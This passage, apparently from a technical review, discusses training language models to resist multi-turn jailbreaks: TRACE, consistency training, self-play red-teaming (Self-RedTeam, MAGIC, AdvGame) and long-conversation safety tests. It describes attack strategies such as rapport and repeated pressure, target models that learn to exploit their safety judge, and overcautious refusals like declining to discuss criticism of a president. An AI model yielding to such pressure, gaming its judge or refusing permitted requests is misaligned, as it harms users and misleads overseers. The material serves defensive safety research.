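where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{align}}$ combines the losses on the two replies and $\lambda_{\mathrm{ret}}$ sets the strength of the penalty. In a plain training step, a shorter gradient moves the model's parameters less, which should disturb its other behaviour less. To save computation, the method approximates the penalty by taking a second gradient a short distance $\xi$ away and mixing the two.

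### What the bound does and doesn't prove

The paper proves that no loss on single prompts, its own included, can limit the risk in conversations without further assumptions. Two models could behave identically on every training prompt while one gives unsafe replies throughout every longer conversation and the other gives none. With assumptions about how behaviour carries over, it derives the bound

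$$R\le\left[1-\rho\left(1-e^{2\varepsilon-\Delta}\right)\right]B+L$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $R$ | Expected number of unsafe replies when an attacker talks to the trained model for a fixed number of turns |
| $B$ | Risk budget: the probability that the original model would put on unsafe next tokens, added up over the risky positions in the trained model's conversations |
| $\rho$ | Share of $B$ at covered positions, each of which has a counterpart in the training data with the same harmful intent |
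| $\Delta$ | Suppression: training cuts unsafe probability at those counterparts to at most $e^{-\Delta}$ of its old value |
| $\varepsilon$ | Transfer slack: moving between a training position and its counterpart in a conversation can cost a factor of up to $e^{\varepsilon}$, once for each of the two models |
| $L$ | Leakage: unsafe probability that training adds at positions it doesn't cover |

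Suppose $\rho=0.8$, $\Delta=2$, $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $L=0$. Training cuts the unsafe probability to $e^{-2}$, or 14%, of its original value at the training positions, but the slack $\varepsilon$ weakens this to $e^{-1}$, or 37%, at the covered positions in conversations. The bound is then $1-0.8\times(1-0.37)$, or about 49% of the budget. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 instead, the guaranteed reduction disappears. The circuit-breaker results suggest that a conversation's history can change how a model treats the same harmful words, which is a reason to worry about $\varepsilon$.

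The 49% is relative to $B$, which measures how the original model would behave in the trained model's conversations. Those may be more dangerous than the conversations the original model has itself. Suppose the original model usually gives in at turn 3, which ends the attack, and averages 0.8 unsafe replies per conversation. The trained model refuses at turn 3, so the attacker tries other approaches and creates situations the original model never faced. If $B$ is 2 over those longer conversations, the bound allows the trained model 0.99 unsafe replies, more than the original model's 0.8. The researchers also didn't estimate $\rho$ or $\varepsilon$ for any model. The bound identifies what transfer depends on, but the evidence that the method works comes from the experiments.

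### The experiments

The researchers trained five open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and tested them with seven multi-turn attacks. Five of the attacks adapted to the model's replies, and two replayed fixed user messages. An attack succeeded if the judge marked any reply in the conversation as harmful. The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over the seven attacks except in the last column.

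| Model | Before training | Best other method | *TRACE* | *TRACE*, X-Teaming only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 62.3 | 53.1 | 26.5 | 44.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.9 | 58.9 | 27.1 | 34.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 56.4 | 49.9 | 27.3 | 76.7 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 59.9 | 42.8 | 29.5 | 63.5 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 47.1 | 54.7 | 34.4 | 50.9 |

*TRACE* had the lowest attack success rate in all 35 combinations of model and attack. Its average was 28.98%, compared with 52.81% for W-DOOR and 51.88% when the best other method is chosen for each model. Scores on MMLU and HellaSwag, two standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, fell by at most 1.23 points.

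Some of the figures are probably copying errors. All seven attacks have exactly the same success rates against the original Qwen-3.5-27B as against the original Llama-3.1-8B, and W-DOOR's results on Qwen-3.6-27B match its results on Llama on six. Without Qwen-3.6-27B, the averages are 27.6% for the new method and 51.3% for W-DOOR, so the gap doesn't depend on that row. W-DOOR ran without its token weights or harmless data on both 27B models, which may have made its results worse.

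The researchers chose the settings on Llama using the same benchmarks they report, and the results were sensitive to those settings. The average success rate on Llama was 43.6% with $\lambda=0$, where each token gets credit only for its own evidence, and 40.3% with $\lambda=0.9$. The reported Llama result is therefore probably too favorable. Similar settings also worked on the other four models, which is better evidence, though the attacks were the same. All the runs used one training seed, so the averages don't show how much the results would vary with another.

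The most convincing results are on MHJ, the collection of attacks by human red teamers, where the new method beat the best alternative by 22 to 39 points on each model. A separate classifier judged those attacks. GPT-4o-mini judged most of the others, and in one published example it counted a refusal as a successful attack.

Single-turn data can evidently improve resistance in conversations, but the experiments don't show that multi-turn data is unnecessary. They trained every method on the same 400 single exchanges, even X-Boundary, whose developers normally include conversations. Single-turn data alone also doesn't help reliably, since all but one of the methods left Qwen-3.6-27B less resistant than it was before training.

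Comparisons across papers don't settle the matter. Ren and colleagues' multi-turn data reduced ActorBreaker's success rate against Llama 3 8B from 78% to 32%. The new method wasn't trained on that attack, but it reduced the rate by a similar proportion on Llama 3.1 8B, from 58% to 22%. However, the two tests used different models, attackers and judges. The other *TRACE* compared methods including STAIR, which was trained on 50,000 examples with no multi-turn attacks. A method trained on about 4,900 conversations did best against most attacks, but the methods differed in more than their data. A direct test would train on the same 400 requests twice with the same loss, once with each request alone and once with each at the end of a conversation that applies pressure.

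### Remaining failures and needless refusals

X-Teaming still succeeded against the trained models in 54% of cases on average. Its budget was by far the largest, at about 70 turns per request, compared with a median of ten or fewer for the other attacks. Small risks compound over that many attempts, as in the earlier calculation. Some other gains were slight. On Qwen-3.6-27B, for example, the success rate of an attack called RACE fell from 32.2% to 30.9%.

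The researchers measured needless refusals only on Llama and only with single prompts. The share of safe XSTest prompts that it refused rose from 5.5% to 17.2%. Reducing the gradient penalty's radius $\xi$ from 0.05 to 0.01 lowered refusals to 12.2% but raised the average attack success rate from 27.1% to 31.3%. At $\xi=0.2$, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time and the model refused 47.5% of the safe prompts. The penalty can't simply replace harmless examples, because a larger radius increased needless refusals. The small losses on MMLU and HellaSwag don't show that such refusals are rare, since those tests are scored by comparing the probabilities of fixed answers and the model has no way to refuse.

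The paper reports no tests on harmless long conversations. One of its examples suggests why they are needed. A simulated user asks about common criticisms of political leaders, then asks which of those criticisms people most often make of the current president. The model refuses, describing criticism of political leaders as illegal or harmful. The judge records a failed attack, so this needless refusal is treated as resistance in the success rates.

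### Consistency training

Another approach uses the model's good behaviour on a plain request to correct its behaviour under pressure. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) introduced the basic method, usually called BCT. The developer writes a clean prompt and a wrapped one that adds something irrelevant, such as the user's preferred answer. The model answers the clean prompt, and supervised fine-tuning teaches it to give that answer to the wrapped one:

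$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCT}}=-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid p_{\mathrm{wrapped}}),\qquad y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid p_{\mathrm{clean}})$$

Training on one kind of bias also reduced eight others, so a model can learn something broader than a particular cue.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied BCT to harmful requests. They kept only the cases where a model refused the plain request but answered it when it came with role-play, extra text or a list of harmless requests, so each example shows a model giving way to pressure within a single message. With 830 to 1,330 such examples per model, BCT reduced the attack success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash on one benchmark from 67.8% to 2.9%, but it also made the model substantially less willing to answer harmless prompts that looked harmful. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding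 harmless examples would fix this, but they didn't test it.

They also tried matching the model's internal activations on the two prompts, a method they call activation consistency training (ACT). After ACT, attacks succeeded 38.1% of the time and the models answered 88.3% of the harmless prompts, compared with 5.7% and 75.5% after BCT. Each figure is an average over two benchmarks. ACT and BCT reduced sycophancy about equally.

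The experiments compared training a model on its own replies with training it on another model's. For sycophancy, replies from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo were no better than the model's own and usually worse. For harmful requests, replies from the previous model generation were sometimes better. Another model's replies may therefore be acceptable if that model is nearly as capable.

Consistency training can only spread behaviour that the model already has. If the model answers the clean prompt badly, training will make it answer badly more consistently. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) names this danger in its title. Irpan and colleagues avoided the problem by removing cases where the clean answer was unsafe.

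### Rapport and arguments about values

Irpan and colleagues used only single-message prompts, but their method could extend to conversations. For the tutor, the wrapped prompt might be the pressured conversation up to turn 7, and the clean one a direct request for two paragraphs of a graded essay. The assistant would decline the direct request and learn to give the same reply at turn 7. However, that reply wouldn't acknowledge the paragraph the assistant had already written. Irpan and colleagues also warn that their models might learn to ignore too much. Here, if the history contained the school's confirmation that the exercise was ungraded, training would teach the assistant to ignore that too.

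A better clean version would remove only the pressure. For rapport, the developer could delete the student's thanks and praise, keep the outline and drafts, and train the assistant to reply as it would without the compliments. The request need not be harmful, since the student might only want an honest opinion of a weak draft. The training pairs should include repeated pressure, since *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that, in all three models it tested, opinions stated over several rounds produced more sycophancy than opinions stated once. *SPINE* (2026) would be a harder test because it challenges models for up to 25 turns and adapts each challenge to the last reply.

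Some of what the developer deletes may deserve a response. *FIGS* (2026) scores unwarranted agreement separately from genuine empathy because a model can recognise what someone feels without endorsing their mistakes. A student who is afraid of failing should get a kinder reply than one who isn't, but the assistant still shouldn't hand over a finished paragraph. If the developer deletes the student's fear along with the flattery, the assistant learns to ignore both.

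Arguments about values are harder for both methods. Suppose a user spends ten turns persuading a model that loyalty to a friend matters more than honesty, and the model agrees slightly more each time. There may be no harmful request to train on and no single bad reply to suppress. Few positions would have a counterpart in the training data, so $\rho$ in the bound would be close to zero. With $\rho=0.1$ and the other values from the worked case, the budget would fall only to 94%.

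Consistency training would need a version of the conversation without the argument. The original BCT paper points out that this is impossible for some biases, such as a preference for answers in a certain position, because every list has an order. A developer can delete an argument, but a model that always learns to reply as though nobody had made it will ignore good arguments as well as bad ones, the same stubbornness that resist-only training produced. The developer would have to decide which arguments should change the answer and use consistency training only for the rest.

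## Training the simulated user together with the model

A fixed set of training conversations becomes less useful as the target model learns from it. Suppose students can press the tutoring assistant in ten ways, the training set covers six of them, and the assistant initially fails 40% of the time against each. Training cuts this to 2% for the six and leaves the other four at 40%. Tests on new conversations from the same generator would show a failure rate of about 2%, although the rate across all ten ways is about 17%. More training on the set changes little, because almost every reply is already good. SafeMTData had this weakness. A model trained on it resisted ActorBreaker fairly well but X-Teaming hardly at all.

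One remedy is to train the simulated user too, so that it keeps searching for tactics that still work on the model. *MTSA* does this in alternating rounds. Three other methods center training on the contest between the two models. All three deal with harmful requests, and none provides evidence on a model's wider ranking of values. In their published training algorithms, the simulated user writes one message and the target model writes one reply. Multi-turn conversations appear only in testing, if at all.

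### The loop and its two rewards

In the tutor's case, the developer would give the simulated student either a goal that involves pressure, such as getting an essay written, or a harmless one, such as getting comments on a draft. The two models talk and a judge scores the conversation. The target model earns reward for keeping the rule under pressure and for helping when the goal is harmless. The simulated student earns reward for getting a paragraph out of the target model or, when its goal is harmless, for provoking a needless refusal. Without the harmless goals, the target model could earn full reward by refusing every request. The judge also has to check that the simulated student keeps to its assigned goal. Otherwise a student with a harmless goal could earn reward by asking for the essay and being refused.

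The developer can update the target model and the simulated user together after every batch, or alternate, freezing one while the other trains. Freezing gives the model being trained a fixed opponent, but that model may learn to beat only that version of its opponent. In either case, once the target model learns to resist a tactic, the tactic stops earning reward and training moves the simulated user towards other tactics.

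### Self-RedTeam: one model on both sides

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) have a single model play both the simulated user and the target. Their method, Self-RedTeam, starts from 26,000 plain requests, half of them harmful. The model rewrites half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones to make it harder to tell which kind they are. The same model, under different instructions, then answers without seeing the private reasoning behind the rewrite. The WildGuard classifier decides whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply refuses. If the harm verdict and the refusal verdict are worth one point each, the target's reward is as follows.

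| Request | Safe refusal | Safe reply that doesn't refuse | Harmful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Harmless | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The simulated user receives the model's reward with the sign reversed, so this part of the game is zero-sum. Training also adds smaller rewards for using the right format and preserving the request's original intent.

This reward favours refusing a harmful request over giving a safe partial answer, unless the classifier counts the partial answer as a refusal. It would not teach the tutor to offer comments in place of a paragraph. It also does not measure the quality of the help. To protect that quality, Liu and colleagues mixed in 30,000 of the original model's answers to ordinary requests. The win rate of Qwen2.5-14B on AlpacaEval 2, a test of everyday requests, fell from 36.9% to 21.0% without these answers but was 38.1% with them.

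### What the equilibrium argument guarantees

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Liu and colleagues prove that if the two players reach such an equilibrium, the target model is safe on every prompt. They assume that an unsafe reply scores −1, a safe reply at least 0, and a bare refusal 0.

At equilibrium, the target gives no unsafe reply to any prompt, even one that the simulated user never sends. If it did, the simulated user could send that prompt every time and hold the target to an average of −1. Since the simulated user is already doing as well as it can at equilibrium, the target's average would already have to be −1. But the target could then raise its average to at least 0 by refusing everything, so this would not be an equilibrium.

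"Safe" here means safe according to the judge. The reward used in training doesn't quite fit the proof, because a harmful reply to a harmless request scores 0 in the table above, where the proof needs −1. Liu and colleagues address needless refusal in an appendix by allowing only target models that don't refuse harmless requests, and they state that the theorem then applies unchanged. But the proof relies on a model that refuses everything, which this restriction excludes. It would instead need a fallback model that answers every harmless request and is never unsafe, and nobody knows in advance that the training can produce one.

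The theorem also describes an equilibrium but doesn't guarantee that training will reach it, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Their runs stopped after 200 steps. Two models that keep adjusting to each other can cycle without settling. For example, the tutor might learn to resist flattery while getting worse at resisting claims of urgency, then the reverse. The proof also assumes the simulated user can send any prompt, but a trained one, unlike real users, explores only rewrites of its starting requests and is penalized for straying from the original model's style.

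The same argument would apply to attacks spread over many messages if the score covered the whole conversation and refusing throughout earned 0. But there would be far more possible attacks, so a trained simulated user would cover an even smaller share of them.

### MAGIC: two models that take turns

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses separate models for the simulated user and the target, because opposing rewards can pull one set of parameters in conflicting directions. It trains the two models alternately. While the simulated user is frozen, the target writes a group of replies to each message, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. The simulated user then writes a group of messages and learns in the same way while the target is frozen. The rewards for harm and refusal are close to Self-RedTeam's and still zero-sum, except that the simulated user also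 gets a format reward. The judge is a different classifier, Qwen3Guard.

Wen and colleagues also prove a safety theorem, because they consider the earlier one too weak. Models choose their replies partly at random, and Liu and colleagues' argument then guarantees only that the average score for each prompt is at least 0. If $p$ is the chance of an unsafe reply and $q$ is the average score of the safe ones, this means

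$$-p+(1-p)q\ge 0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p\le\frac{q}{1+q}$$

With $q=1$, half of the replies to a prompt could be unsafe. Wen and colleagues use a stricter kind of equilibrium, in which the target gives its best reply to every prompt, including those nobody sends, so every reply it might give is safe. This assumption is nearly as strong as the conclusion, though, because a model that always gives the highest-scoring reply is safe by the judge's standard whoever it faces. The proof never uses the simulated user's strategy.

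*MAGIC* calls its framework multi-turn, but its training algorithm uses one message and one reply. For a multi-turn experiment, Wen and colleagues changed the simulated user's instructions so that the user could react to earlier replies. They don't make clear whether the model they tested had been trained on such exchanges.

### AdvGame: a game that isn't zero-sum

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, also use separate models but update both at once. They argue that a zero-sum reward makes the simulated user's task too easy, because confusing the target counts as a win. Suppose a reply earns a point for complying with a request, or a point for deflecting it, which means declining while offering safe related information. For a harmful request, the rewards would be:

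| Target's reply | Target | Simulated user, zero-sum | Simulated user, AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deflects | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Is gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Complies | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The zero-sum reward reverses the target's score, so the simulated user gains as much when the target produces gibberish as when it gives a harmful answer. AdvGame instead swaps the target's two goals, rewarding the simulated user when the target complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. Gibberish then earns no reward.

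The criticism only partly applies to Self-RedTeam. Under the point values above, its simulated user would earn 0 points if the target answered a harmful request with gibberish, compared with 2 for a harmful answer. The bigger gap is on harmless requests, where the target could earn the full 2 points for gibberish if the classifier detects neither harm nor a refusal.

AdvGame also trains on preferences, because Paulus and colleagues expect a language model to choose the better of two replies more reliably than it can score one. For each starting request, the simulated user writes two versions and the target writes two replies to each. The judge picks the better reply to each version, then compares the two chosen replies to decide which version was the stronger attack. If only one version keeps the original intent, it wins automatically. The simulated user and the target both train on the resulting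 pairs with DPO or a similar method. Each model generates its text using a running average of its recent parameters, which makes training steadier.

### Results on conversations, refusals and general ability

The table shows the percentages each paper reports for Qwen2.5-7B before and after training. The papers use different judges and settings, so only changes within a column are meaningful. Instruction following is measured with IFEval in the first two columns and with the harder IFBench in the third.

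| Test | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming, multi-turn attack success | 88.0 → 80.0 | 94.9 → 85.4 | – |
| HarmBench, single-message attack success | 27.8 → 16.1 | 36.3 → 5.5 | 31.6 → 4.7 |
| WildJailbreak, harmless prompts disguised as attacks, answered | 99.2 → 97.9 | 99.2 → 96.8 | 100.0 → 94.4 |
| XSTest, harmless prompts that sound harmful, answered | 94.8 → 96.0 | 94.0 → 94.5 | 82.4 → 81.2 |
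| MMLU, general knowledge | 71.7 → 71.9 | 73.3 → 73.5 | 71.8 → 71.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2, everyday requests | 33.4 → 34.9 | 33.7 → 33.2 | 29.9 → 27.6 |
| Instruction following | 74.3 → 68.4 | 74.9 → 74.5 | 29.4 → 30.7 |

The gains are large against single-message attacks but small against multi-turn ones. Self-RedTeam lowered X-Teaming's success rate by eight points, but that is four of 50 harmful aims and could be chance. Its gain was clearer on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, where the rate fell from 88% to 62%. Wen and colleagues also counted individual multi-turn attempts, of which 50.7% succeeded before training, 50.4% after Self-RedTeam and 43.0% after MAGIC. Training against an opponent that adapts seems to give only limited resistance to multi-turn attacks if the training uses single messages. Training on the fixed conversations in XGuard-Train roughly halved X-Teaming's success against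 a Qwen model of the same size, though X-Teaming had generated those conversations. Paulus and colleagues' main results include no multi-turn test.

Other models had larger losses as they became more resistant. AdvGame reduced the share of disguised harmless prompts that Llama 3.1 8B answered from 98.8% to 69.9%, so it's hard to agree with Paulus and colleagues that the loss in compliance is slight. MAGIC lowered Qwen2.5-14B's scores by about five points on XSTest and seven on AlpacaEval 2. Self-RedTeam lowered IFEval scores by six to nine points on each of its four standard models, which its headline claim of minimal damage to general ability does not reflect.

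### Which ingredients matter

In Paulus and colleagues' own comparison on Qwen2.5-7B, 4.7% of HarmBench attacks succeeded against the model trained with AdvGame, compared with 16.8% for Self-RedTeam. AdvGame also used far more computation, up to 48 hours on 16 GPUs compared with about three hours on four. An intermediate version kept the separate models and swapped rewards but used numerical scores instead of preferences. Its rate was 14.9%, so most of the improvement on HarmBench came with the change to preferences. On WildJailbreak, the rates were 41.1% for Self-RedTeam, 22.3% for the intermediate version and 8.5% for AdvGame, so more than half of the improvement came before that change.

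Removing parts of AdvGame one at a time showed that the running average mattered most on HarmBench. Attacks succeeded 19.9% of the time without it, 14.1% with a judge that scored each reply on its own, and 5.1% with a simulated user that learned only the output format and not how to attack. No version in the comparison used zero-sum rewards, so the case against them rests more on the argument about gibberish than on an experiment.

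A simulated user that learns seems to help, but not always in the same way. In AdvGame, stopping the simulated user from learning to attack raised the success rate of WildJailbreak's attacks from 8.5% to 16.6%. In MAGIC, freezing the simulated user after its initial training made the target more resistant to those attacks (12.7% succeeded, compared with 19.8%) but less helpful. The target answered only 81.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 94.5%, and lost about ten points on AlpacaEval 2.

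Liu and colleagues' comparison is harder to interpret. When Qwen2.5-14B was trained without a simulated user, 50.5% of WildJailbreak's attacks succeeded, compared with 37.2% after training with Self-RedTeam. But the model trained without a simulated user seems to have seen only plain requests in training, so the difference combines the benefit of training on rewritten requests at all with the benefit of an opponent that adapts. On HarmBench's attacks, the two kinds of training did about equally well with the 7-billion-parameter model (15.9% and 16.1%).

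### How joint training goes wrong

A simulated user can settle on one successful tactic and repeat it. When Liu and colleagues trained theirs against a frozen target, GPT-4o classified 86.3% of its attacks under a single tactic. When both sides trained, no tactic exceeded 30%. They summarise variety as an effective number of tactics,

$$N=2^{H},\qquad H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of attacks that mainly use tactic $i$. It was 1.9 with the frozen target and 4.6 with both sides training. If the tutor's simulated students used four tactics equally often, $N$ would be 4. If one tactic made up 85% and the other three 5% each, it would be about 1.8. The developer can track this number after every round, preferably for whole sequences of tactics.

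Attacks can be varied but still weak, so Wen and colleagues test saved versions of the simulated user against saved versions of the target. These tests also expose circular learning, in which the target learns to resist newer attacks but becomes vulnerable to older ones again. For example, a tutor might resist this week's simulated student but give way to last month's. Training against some older versions of the simulated user as well should make circular learning less likely.

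The simulated user sometimes refuses to write attacks. Llama 3.1 8B refused in 25.3% of 4,527 samples from Self-RedTeam's training, while the Qwen models almost never refused. Liu and colleagues suspect that Llama's existing safety training carries over to the attacker role because the two roles share parameters. Wen and colleagues avoided this by first fine-tuning the simulated user on example attacks, and Paulus and colleagues by starting from a copy of Llama with its refusals removed.

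When the simulated user refuses to attack, the target model can appear to have improved. If a quarter of the attacks never happen, a target that fails 40% of real attacks appears to fail 30%. The problem grows with conversation length, because the simulated user has more turns in which to drop its role. A separate judge should check that the simulated user's messages still pursue the assigned goal, and exclude conversations where they don't from the attack success rate.

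When the judge is the weak point, both models can learn to exploit its mistakes. Reward then rises while independent measures get worse. AdvGame's learning curves looked better with the judge that scored replies singly, although the final model was three times as vulnerable on HarmBench. (The curves come from different judges, so this is only a hint.)

An obvious check is to rescore the replies with a judge that wasn't used in training, and *MAGIC* reports figures for one. On plain HarmBench requests, its training judge and GPT-4o rated similar shares of the original Qwen2.5-7B's replies as harmful (25.0% and 25.6%). After training, the shares were 1.9% and 13.4%. This looks like exploitation of the training judge, but the gap was no smaller for Self-RedTeam (4.7% and 19.4%), which had trained with a different classifier. The two classifiers may miss the same harmful replies, or the two tests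 may differ in some other way. GPT-4o still found an improvement, but a much smaller one. A person should read a sample of the replies on which the judges disagree.

The target model can also learn to refuse many harmless prompts, and XSTest, the usual test for this, may miss it. Liu and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B without private reasoning that gave harmful replies to only 0.4% of the attacks in one benchmark. It answered 98.5% of XSTest's harmless prompts but only 52.8% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmless ones. A control in *MAGIC* that trained on plain requests answered 99.6% of the XSTest prompts and 49.6% of the disguised ones. Another defence that Liu and colleagues tested on Llama showed the opposite pattern, answering 0.4% of the XSTest prompts and 82.4% of the disguised ones.

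A developer therefore needs both kinds of harmless prompt and, because these are single messages, matched harmless conversations too. The tutor's developer should test the assistant on all of these after each round and go back to an earlier version if the assistant starts turning honest students away, even if its resistance to the simulated user is still improving.

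## Testing resistance deep into long conversations

Most of the training conversations described so far are short. XGuard-Train averages about five turns, and the joint training methods use one message and one reply. A real tutoring session can run to fifty turns, and a model that follows the school's rule for five may break it by then for several reasons. The simplest reason is that the student gets more attempts, so the small risk of giving in each time adds up even if the assistant is as firm at turn 50 as at turn 1. The history is also longer, so the student's latest request is a smaller part of what the model processes. That history may contain more of the assistant's own concessions, which the student can cite. The school's rule, at the start of the conversation, may also be tens of thousands of tokens back.

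A rule's distance from the current turn matters mainly when the rule is in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's first message. A priority learned in training is in the model's parameters, so it has no position in the conversation.

Most of the evidence in this section is about harmful requests. One study tracks a value and another tracks a list of facts and rules over a hundred turns or more, but neither puts the model under sustained pressure to abandon them.

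### Changing one cause at a time

An ordinary fifty-turn test changes all four causes at once. To separate them, the tester can write conversation histories in advance, end each with the same request, and record whether the model gives in in its next reply. For the tutor, the final request could be for two more paragraphs of the essay.

| Cause | What the tester changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
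| Attempts | Number of fresh replies to one history: 1, 5 or 25 | The history |
| Tokens | Harmless course material placed before the rule: none, 10,000 or 50,000 tokens | Everything from the rule onwards |
| Concessions | Number of earlier replies that supply essay sentences: 0, 1 or 4 | Number of turns, length of each reply, position of the rule |
| Distance | Whether 50,000 tokens of course material come before or after the rule | Total length and the wording of every message |

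Sampling several fresh replies to the same conversation history isolates the effect of the number of attempts, because each reply is generated without seeing the others. The tester can compare how often the model gives in at least once across 25 fresh replies with how often it gives in at least once during 25 requests in one conversation. If it gives in more often in the conversation, something in the growing history is weakening its resistance, but if it gives in less often, its earlier refusals may be helping it resist.

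Each comparison needs about 430 conversations per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in failures from 5% to 10% at the usual 5% significance level. This is practical because the histories already exist and each test needs only one new reply. The tester should also run a condition with all four causes at their highest levels, since together they may cause more failures than their separate effects suggest.

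The developer could use the results to decide what to train. If the number of attempts explains most of the failures, the developer has to lower the failure rate at every turn, and training on short conversations may be enough. If conversation length in tokens matters, some of the pressured exchanges in the training set should follow long harmless histories. If earlier concessions matter, the training set needs more examples of the model making one concession and then stopping. If distance from the rule matters, the developer could repeat the rule later in the conversation instead of training the model.

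Attempts also differ in how risky they are. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) calculates a minimum chance that a model stays safe throughout a conversation. It groups similar points in conversations into clusters, then uses one minimum chance of safety for turns that stay within a cluster and another for turns that move between clusters. Suppose the model is at least 99.9% safe on each turn that stays and 98% safe on each turn that moves. Over 50 turns with four moves, the minimum is $0.999^{46}\times0.98^4$, or about 88%. The simpler method of using the worst chance, 98%, for every turn would give only 36%.

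Measured safety exceeded the calculated minimum for six models, as it should if the lower bound is valid, but that doesn't mean the bound is close to the true value. The distinction between staying on one subject and switching is still useful for designing tests. A tutor might be reliable through fifty turns about one essay but fail when the student switches to a chemistry report and back, so the simulated students should sometimes change the subject.

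### A worked survival table

Prepared histories can isolate a cause, but they don't show how often the model would reach those situations itself. To measure that, the tester needs live conversations with a simulated student. The table gives invented results for 200 conversations with a tutor trained on five-turn examples. Some conversations end early for other reasons, such as the simulated student dropping its role, and for simplicity the table removes them from the count at the end of a block of turns.

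| Turns | Tokens by the end | Still holding at the start | Gave way | Left for other reasons | Share that held in this block | Share still holding overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 3,000 | 200 | 6 | 4 | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| 6–10 | 6,000 | 190 | 8 | 2 | 95.8% | 92.9% |
| 11–20 | 12,000 | 180 | 18 | 2 | 90.0% | 83.6% |
| 21–30 | 18,000 | 160 | 24 | 6 | 85.0% | 71.1% |
| 31–40 | 24,000 | 130 | 26 | 4 | 80.0% | 56.9% |
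| 41–50 | 30,000 | 100 | 25 | 0 | 75.0% | 42.6% |

The last column is the product of the block shares, as in the survival formula given earlier. A five-turn test of this tutor would show 97% resistance, although the tutor resists through turn 50 in only 43% of conversations.

The table can also be used to separate the effect of repeated attempts from other causes. If the tutor had kept its initial failure rate, $0.97^{10}$, or 74%, of conversations would have held to the end. More attempts at the same risk therefore account for 26 percentage points of the loss, and something else accounts for another 31. The projection is uncertain because it rests on six failures, and a 95% interval for the first block gives projections from about 52% to 87%. The observed result still falls below that range, with its own interval running from about 35% to 50%.

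The per-turn failure rate rises from about 0.6% in the first block to 2.8% in the last. This rise is especially informative because differences between conversations normally push the rate down, as explained earlier.

The token column matters because the number of turns alone doesn't show how long a conversation is. If students pasted in a new 2,000-word draft at every turn, the conversation would contain more tokens by turn 10 than it does here by turn 50. Testers should report both turns and tokens. They should also run the same number of turns with harmless students to see whether the tutor holds its rule only by becoming suspicious of everyone.

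### Safety over 51 replies

Salmani and Lewis (2026) ran the closest published study to a fifty-turn test, *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*. They tested three open models on two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the request. They count each message as one step of depth, so a depth of 101 corresponds to 51 replies.

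For short conversations, the researchers had both sides write two alternatives at every step, which produced 2,048 paths in each conversation tree by the sixth reply. They built ten trees for each model and request. Because the number of paths doubles with every message, they couldn't do this for long conversations and instead ran 2,500 single-path conversations per model and request. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled every reply safe or unsafe, and the table shows the percentage labelled safe.

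| Model and request | Turn 1 | Turn 6 | Turn 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100 | 55 | 38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100 | 43 | 22 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100 | 61 | 44 |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85 | 38 | 15 |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100 | 52 | 36 |

On average, the safe rate fell by 47 points between turns 1 and 6 and by only 19 points over the next 45 turns. A short test would therefore have found most of the decline, which fits the earlier evidence that models often yield within the first few turns. The turn-1 figures appear to be based on only 20 replies per row, because each of the ten trees starts with two replies. With so few replies, the true failure rate could be 14% even when the score is 100%, but sampling error of this size is much too small to explain the later falls.

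These rates give the share of replies that were safe at each turn, not the share of conversations that had stayed safe until then, because conversations continued after an unsafe reply. The share of conversations with no unsafe reply can't exceed the lowest rate at any turn, so for Gemma on the medical request it was at most 15%. One advantage of per-turn rates is that they don't fall just because there are more attempts, so the judge did find replies at turn 51 less safe than replies at turn 6.

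Salmani and Lewis don't claim that length caused the decline, because repetition, token count and the model's earlier concessions all increased together. They found that the classifier rated more of the simulated user's messages as safe later in the conversations, while the assistant's replies kept getting worse. Increasingly blatant requests therefore don't explain the decline, though a user can still pursue a harmful aim through innocent-looking messages.

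The researchers could use their existing labels to narrow down the cause. For each turn, they could take the conversations that had been entirely safe until then and calculate what share failed. If that share was steady after turn 6, the later decline would mostly come from conversations in which the model had already given way and continued. If it rose, the model would be getting weaker even in conversations where it had not yet given way. Two requests are too few to show how common such declines are, and a small model talking to a copy of itself may get stuck in patterns that a human user would break.

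### Judges also fail in long contexts

The judge is a larger problem. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested safety classifiers by placing a short harmful text inside harmless Wikipedia passages. As the total length grew from 256 to 32,768 words (over 40,000 tokens in ordinary English), average recall, the share of harmful texts detected, fell from 76.04% to 25.10%. With copies of the harmful text as filler instead, recall fell only from 85.41% to 67.50%. Most of the loss therefore comes from the harmful part becoming a smaller share of the text, and less of it from length alone.

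The table gives recall for five of the classifiers, in per cent.

| Classifier | 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
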